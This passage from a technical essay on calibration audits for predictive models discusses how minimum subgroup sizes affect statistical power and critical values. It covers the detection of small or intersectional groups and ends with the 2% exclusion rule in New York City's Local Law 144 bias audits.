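The critical value for the untrimmed test grows very slowly with sample size, however. Hidalgo and Seo derive a formula for it that depends only on the sample size and the number of parameters. For one parameter, it gives about 3.7 standard errors with 2,000 observations and 3.9 with a million, compared with 3.1 under 5% trimming. At 2,000 observations, an analyst who does not trim would need about a third more data to detect a change in the middle of the sample with 80% power.

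Trimming also has drawbacks. Hidalgo and Seo prove that the trimmed test can miss a change close to either end, however large the sample, if the number of observations between the change and that end grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. They also object that two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data by trimming different shares of it. The same could happen to two auditors who choose different values of ε.

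### What the minimum gains

A calibration audit needs a minimum subgroup size but no maximum. The changepoint test has to trim both ends of its range because it compares two parts of the data, and both must be large enough. The audit compares a subgroup's outcomes with predictions that are known exactly, so only the subgroup has to be large enough.

Critical values of this kind depend only on the range of the search, measured in doublings, so Andrews's published table also applies to the auditor's search. The last column below interpolates between entries in Andrews's table, using the two-sided 10% level as a close approximation to the one-sided 5% level. The middle column is for equal weights on the full-sample scale.

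| Minimum prevalence | Standard errors needed by a group of exactly that size, full-sample scale | Standard errors needed by any group, each total divided by its own standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 19.6 | 2.8 |

On the second scale, small groups do affect the critical value, so a minimum size has a measurable benefit. Lowering the minimum from 5% to 1% raises the critical value from 2.6 to 2.8 for every group, including large ones. The auditor then needs about 9% more data to keep 80% power for a large group, which is a small increase for being able to search groups a fifth of the size.

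These figures rely on a normal approximation, which fails for very small groups. If everyone's probability of the event is 0.20, the first two people in the order both have the event 4% of the time. Their standardized total is then 2.83, a value that two normally distributed residuals would exceed only about 0.2% of the time. A simulated critical value would account for this, but only by raising the threshold for groups of every size. Requiring a minimum of a few dozen people would fix the problem, and in an audit of 50,000 people that is less than 0.1% of the total.

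### How many people a small group needs

Suppose the auditor picks one subgroup in advance. Its event rate is around 0.20, so an outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and its average gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.10. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of people needed in the subgroup is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.4² / 0.10² = 99.

The first number in the brackets comes from the error level and the second from the power. The formula uses the same variance under both hypotheses. If the rate at the edge of the tolerance is 0.20 and the true rate is 0.30, allowing for the larger variance at 0.30 raises the required size to 109.

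The test part needs about 2,000 people to include 99 members of a subgroup with 5% prevalence, and 9,900 if the prevalence is 1%. If only a quarter of the data goes to the test part, as in the single-split methods that Feng and colleagues simulated, the auditor needs about 7,900 and 39,600 people in total. Cross-validation avoids this fourfold increase.

A search needs more people because its critical value is higher. The next table keeps the excess at 0.10 and the prevalence at 5%.

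| How the auditor arrives at the subgroup | Standard errors needed | People needed in the subgroup | People needed in the test part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 1.6 | 99 | 2,000 |
| Search with weights of 0.30 for the subgroup and 0.03 for everyone else | 2.1 | 140 | 2,800 |
| Search with standardized totals, minimum of 5% | 2.6 | 190 | 3,800 |
| Search with standardized totals, minimum of 1% | 2.8 | 210 | 4,200 |
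| List of 1,000 subgroups, with the 5% error level divided equally among them | 3.9 | 360 | 7,200 |
| Search with equal weights on the full-sample scale | 8.8 | 1,480 | 29,500 |

So the choice of statistic matters far more than whether the minimum size is 5% or 1%. The second row also shows why weighting by predicted residual works well when the residual model is good: people whose predictions are miscalibrated then get more weight.

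The rows for searches assume that the residual model ranks exactly the affected people first, which no real model does. If half of the people it ranks first have an excess of zero, the average excess halves and the candidate subgroup needs four times as many people. But the subgroup is also twice as large a share of the population, so the test part only has to double.

### Hidden, diluted and undetectable groups

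The search may still detect miscalibration in a group below the minimum size, because it can add other people to the group to reach the minimum. Adding them weakens the signal, though, and weakens it severely when the group is far below the minimum.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and a model under-predicts risk by 0.30 for a small group but is right for everyone else. The auditor uses standardized totals and gives everyone in the candidate subgroup the same weight. If the group is smaller than the minimum size, the search adds people whose predictions are right until it reaches that size. The table gives the number of people needed in the test part for 80% power.

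| Prevalence of the affected group | With a minimum of 1% | With a minimum of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 800 | 1,100 |
| 2% | 1,700 | 7,800 |
| 1% | 3,300 | 380,000 |
| 0.5% | 21,000 | no number is enough |

With 2,000 people in the test part, the auditor would probably find the 4% group with a minimum of either 1% or 5%. There is enough data to detect the 2% group, but a minimum of 5% mixes it with so many other people that the test would usually miss it. The test would find the 1% group about half the time with a minimum of 1%, but almost never with a minimum of 5%. The choice hardly matters for the 0.5% group, because the test would usually miss it anyway.

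With 8,000 people, the auditor would probably find the 2% group under either minimum. The test would find the 1% group almost every time with a minimum of 1%, but would still miss it with a minimum of 5%. It would miss the 0.5% group under both. More data would help with a minimum of 1%, which only dilutes the group, but no amount of data would help with a minimum of 5%, because the group is then below the padding boundary of 0.8%.

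The same formula gives the smallest prevalence that a search can detect with 80% power, without padding:

p* = (c + 0.84)² × σ² / (e² × n),

where c is the critical value in standard errors, σ is the standard deviation of an outcome, e is the excess of the gap over the tolerance and n is the number of people in the test part. With c at 2.8 and n at 2,000, p* is about 10% for an excess of 0.10 and 1.2% for an excess of 0.30. With n at 50,000, it is 0.4% and 0.05%.

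A minimum well below p* therefore loses little power, because the test would usually have missed the groups that the minimum excludes. The minimum has to be well below p* because power falls gradually as groups get smaller. The test still finds a group about 41% of the time at half of p*, and about 17% of the time at a quarter of p*. An auditor who sets ε equal to p* excludes some groups that the test would have found almost 80% of the time. With ε at a quarter of p*, the test would have found any excluded group with that excess at most about 17% of the time.

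The largest harmless minimum depends on the size of the gap. With 2,000 people in the test part, a quarter of p* is about 2.6% for an excess of 0.10 but only 0.3% for an excess of 0.30. An auditor who worries most about a few patients with badly wrong predictions needs the lower figure. The harmless minimum is also inversely proportional to the sample size, so a hospital that set ε at 5% for its first small audit should lower it as records accumulate, unless it has another reason for the 5%.

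### The objection that the excluded groups are often minorities

Groups smaller than the minimum are often combinations of minority attributes. If three attributes are independent and each applies to 20% of people, any given pair applies to 4% and all three apply to 0.8%. A minimum of 5% therefore excludes even the pairs.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose a requirement, which they call *minimal justice*, that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, particularly those that have historically faced discrimination, than for others. They use it to criticize the rule from Kearns and colleagues, which tolerates larger disparities in smaller groups. The same objection applies to a fixed minimum, because it applies one standard to every group above ε and, apart from whatever padding brings in, none to the groups below.

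They add that a group can be small in the data and large in the population, because datasets tend to under-represent disadvantaged people. Weighting a disparity by the group's share of the data also discourages developers from collecting more data on the group. In their example, a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the disparity rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), although the model has not changed. Under a fixed minimum of 5%, a developer could likewise keep a group out of the audit by holding it below 5% of the sample. The auditor can remove this incentive by defining ε as a share of the population that the model serves, as Feng and colleagues do, and estimating that share from a source the developer doesn't control.

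Himmelreich and colleagues also object to definitions that permit severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people. They argue that such definitions apply the idea of equality inconsistently. Their objection closely fits the pointwise null, which allows a share ε of people to have gaps of any size.

The objection to a minimum size is strongest when the excluded group has enough data to reveal miscalibration. If a group has eight members in the sample, the search would rarely flag it even if it were included, so the minimum takes little protection away from it. The group can still be harmed later if someone takes "no miscalibrated subgroup found" to cover it too.

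### Ways to cover small groups

The most direct remedy is to collect more data on the small groups. If the auditor can directly recruit members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, 99 of them are enough to detect an excess of 0.10, whereas a random sample would need 9,900 people to include that many.

The saving is nearly as large for comparisons between groups, the subject of Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. Their formulas cover differences in accuracy, selection rates and error rates, not calibration. They show that the most efficient design samples each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the metric in that group, which is not always an equal split. Suppose a model is right for 80% of a small group and 90% of everyone else, so the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3. The small group should then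 make up 57% of the sample, and about 300 people are enough for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the group makes up 1% of a random sample, the auditor needs about 9,900. (The tutorial's formula uses 1.96 in place of 1.64, although its hypothesis is one-sided, so it gives somewhat larger numbers.)

Oversampling works only for groups that the auditor can name and find. If a residual model picks out a subgroup that nobody suspected, the auditor would need a second study to oversample it. Oversampling many groups also requires very large samples. Sampling 99 people from each of the 2,592 groups in the European list would take about 257,000 people, before correcting for the number of tests. The tutorial leaves open how to reduce sample sizes for large numbers of intersectional groups.

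A less demanding option is to test a few named groups separately, outside the search and with no minimum size. The auditor could reserve four percentage points of the 5% error level for the search and divide the remaining point among five groups chosen in advance. Each of the five tests would then need about 220 people to detect an excess of 0.10 with 80% power. That is more than twice the 99 needed for a single test, but it doesn't depend on the group's prevalence. A hospital with 50,000 records would have 250 members of a 0.5% group, enough to test that group while keeping ε at 5% for the search.

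Auditors can also pool small groups and test them together. Ten groups of 0.5% with an excess of 0.10 each make up a 5% group with the same excess, and a test part of 2,000 people is enough to detect it. But if only one of the ten has that excess and the rest have none, the average excess is 0.01 and the auditor needs a hundred times as many people. If the model over-predicts for some groups and under-predicts for others, the errors may cancel out entirely. Pooling suits groups for which the auditor has reason to expect the same kind of error, for example because a hospital records their diagnoses in the same incomplete way.

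When none of this is possible, the auditor can report the small groups as unresolved, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends. Reporting "no significant gap" would be misleading, because the test in that paper's simulation detected a real gap in only 9% of the smallest groups, compared with 95% of the largest.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest two tests that show this uncertainty. In the *optimist's* test, the null hypothesis is that the model performs well enough for every group, and the auditor needs evidence to reject it. In the *pessimist's* test, the null hypothesis is that the model fails some group, so the auditor needs evidence to clear the model. If a model is right for 80% of the 25 people in a group, the optimist's test can't rule out an accuracy as high as 93%, and the pessimist's test supports only an accuracy of at least 67%. In a group of 2,500, the figures are 81%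 and 79%.

The same approach works for calibration, with the gap in place of accuracy. A wide interval means that the audit has neither found a problem in the group nor ruled one out. Under the pessimist's test, a developer who wants a good result has to collect more data on small groups, which reverses the incentive that a minimum creates. The optimist's test can reward a developer for having little data, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge. Both tests use the standard error that falls to zero when a tiny group has a perfect record, so an auditor should replace it with a better interval before relying on either test.

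### A 2% exclusion in hiring law

New York City law includes a minimum prevalence, but for selection rates rather than calibration. Employers who use an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The auditor computes the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected category to get the *impact ratio*.

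Section 5-301 of *The Rules of the City of New York* allows an auditor to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it represents less than 2% of the data. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists this exclusion among the changes made to the rule. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. Readers can therefore see which groups were left out and how they fared, which comes close to reporting them as unresolved.

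*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the 2% exclusion as consistent with earlier federal guidance, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, probably the same ones. The city's rule states its own threshold, so rescinding the federal guidelines would not automatically change it.

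The rule's worked examples show that such a minimum can hide disparities and does little to protect against noise. The first example covers 2,571 applicants of known sex and race or ethnicity, so the threshold is about 51 people. Three of the combined categories are smaller: 32 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, 24 Native American men and 17 Native American women. The example includes them anyway, and Native American women have the lowest impact ratio in the table, 0.789. It is the only ratio below 0.80, a common warning level in US employment practice. If the auditor had excluded the three small categories, the lowest ratio would have been 0.806, for Black men.

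But the tool selected seven of those 17 women, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Even if their true selection rate matched that of white men, the most-selected category, the tool would select seven or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. So the table's lowest ratio is poor evidence of bias. Leaving it out would have removed noise, but also the only sign of a possible problem for that group apart from the count and selection rate, which the auditor must publish anyway.

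The second example has only 168 people, and 2% of that is 3.4, so a category of four people qualifies. The table reports impact ratios for two such categories. One of them, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, has a ratio of 1.00 because three of the four scored above the median. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. A minimum share of 2% does not keep such figures out of the table when the sample is this small, so a minimum number of people is needed.
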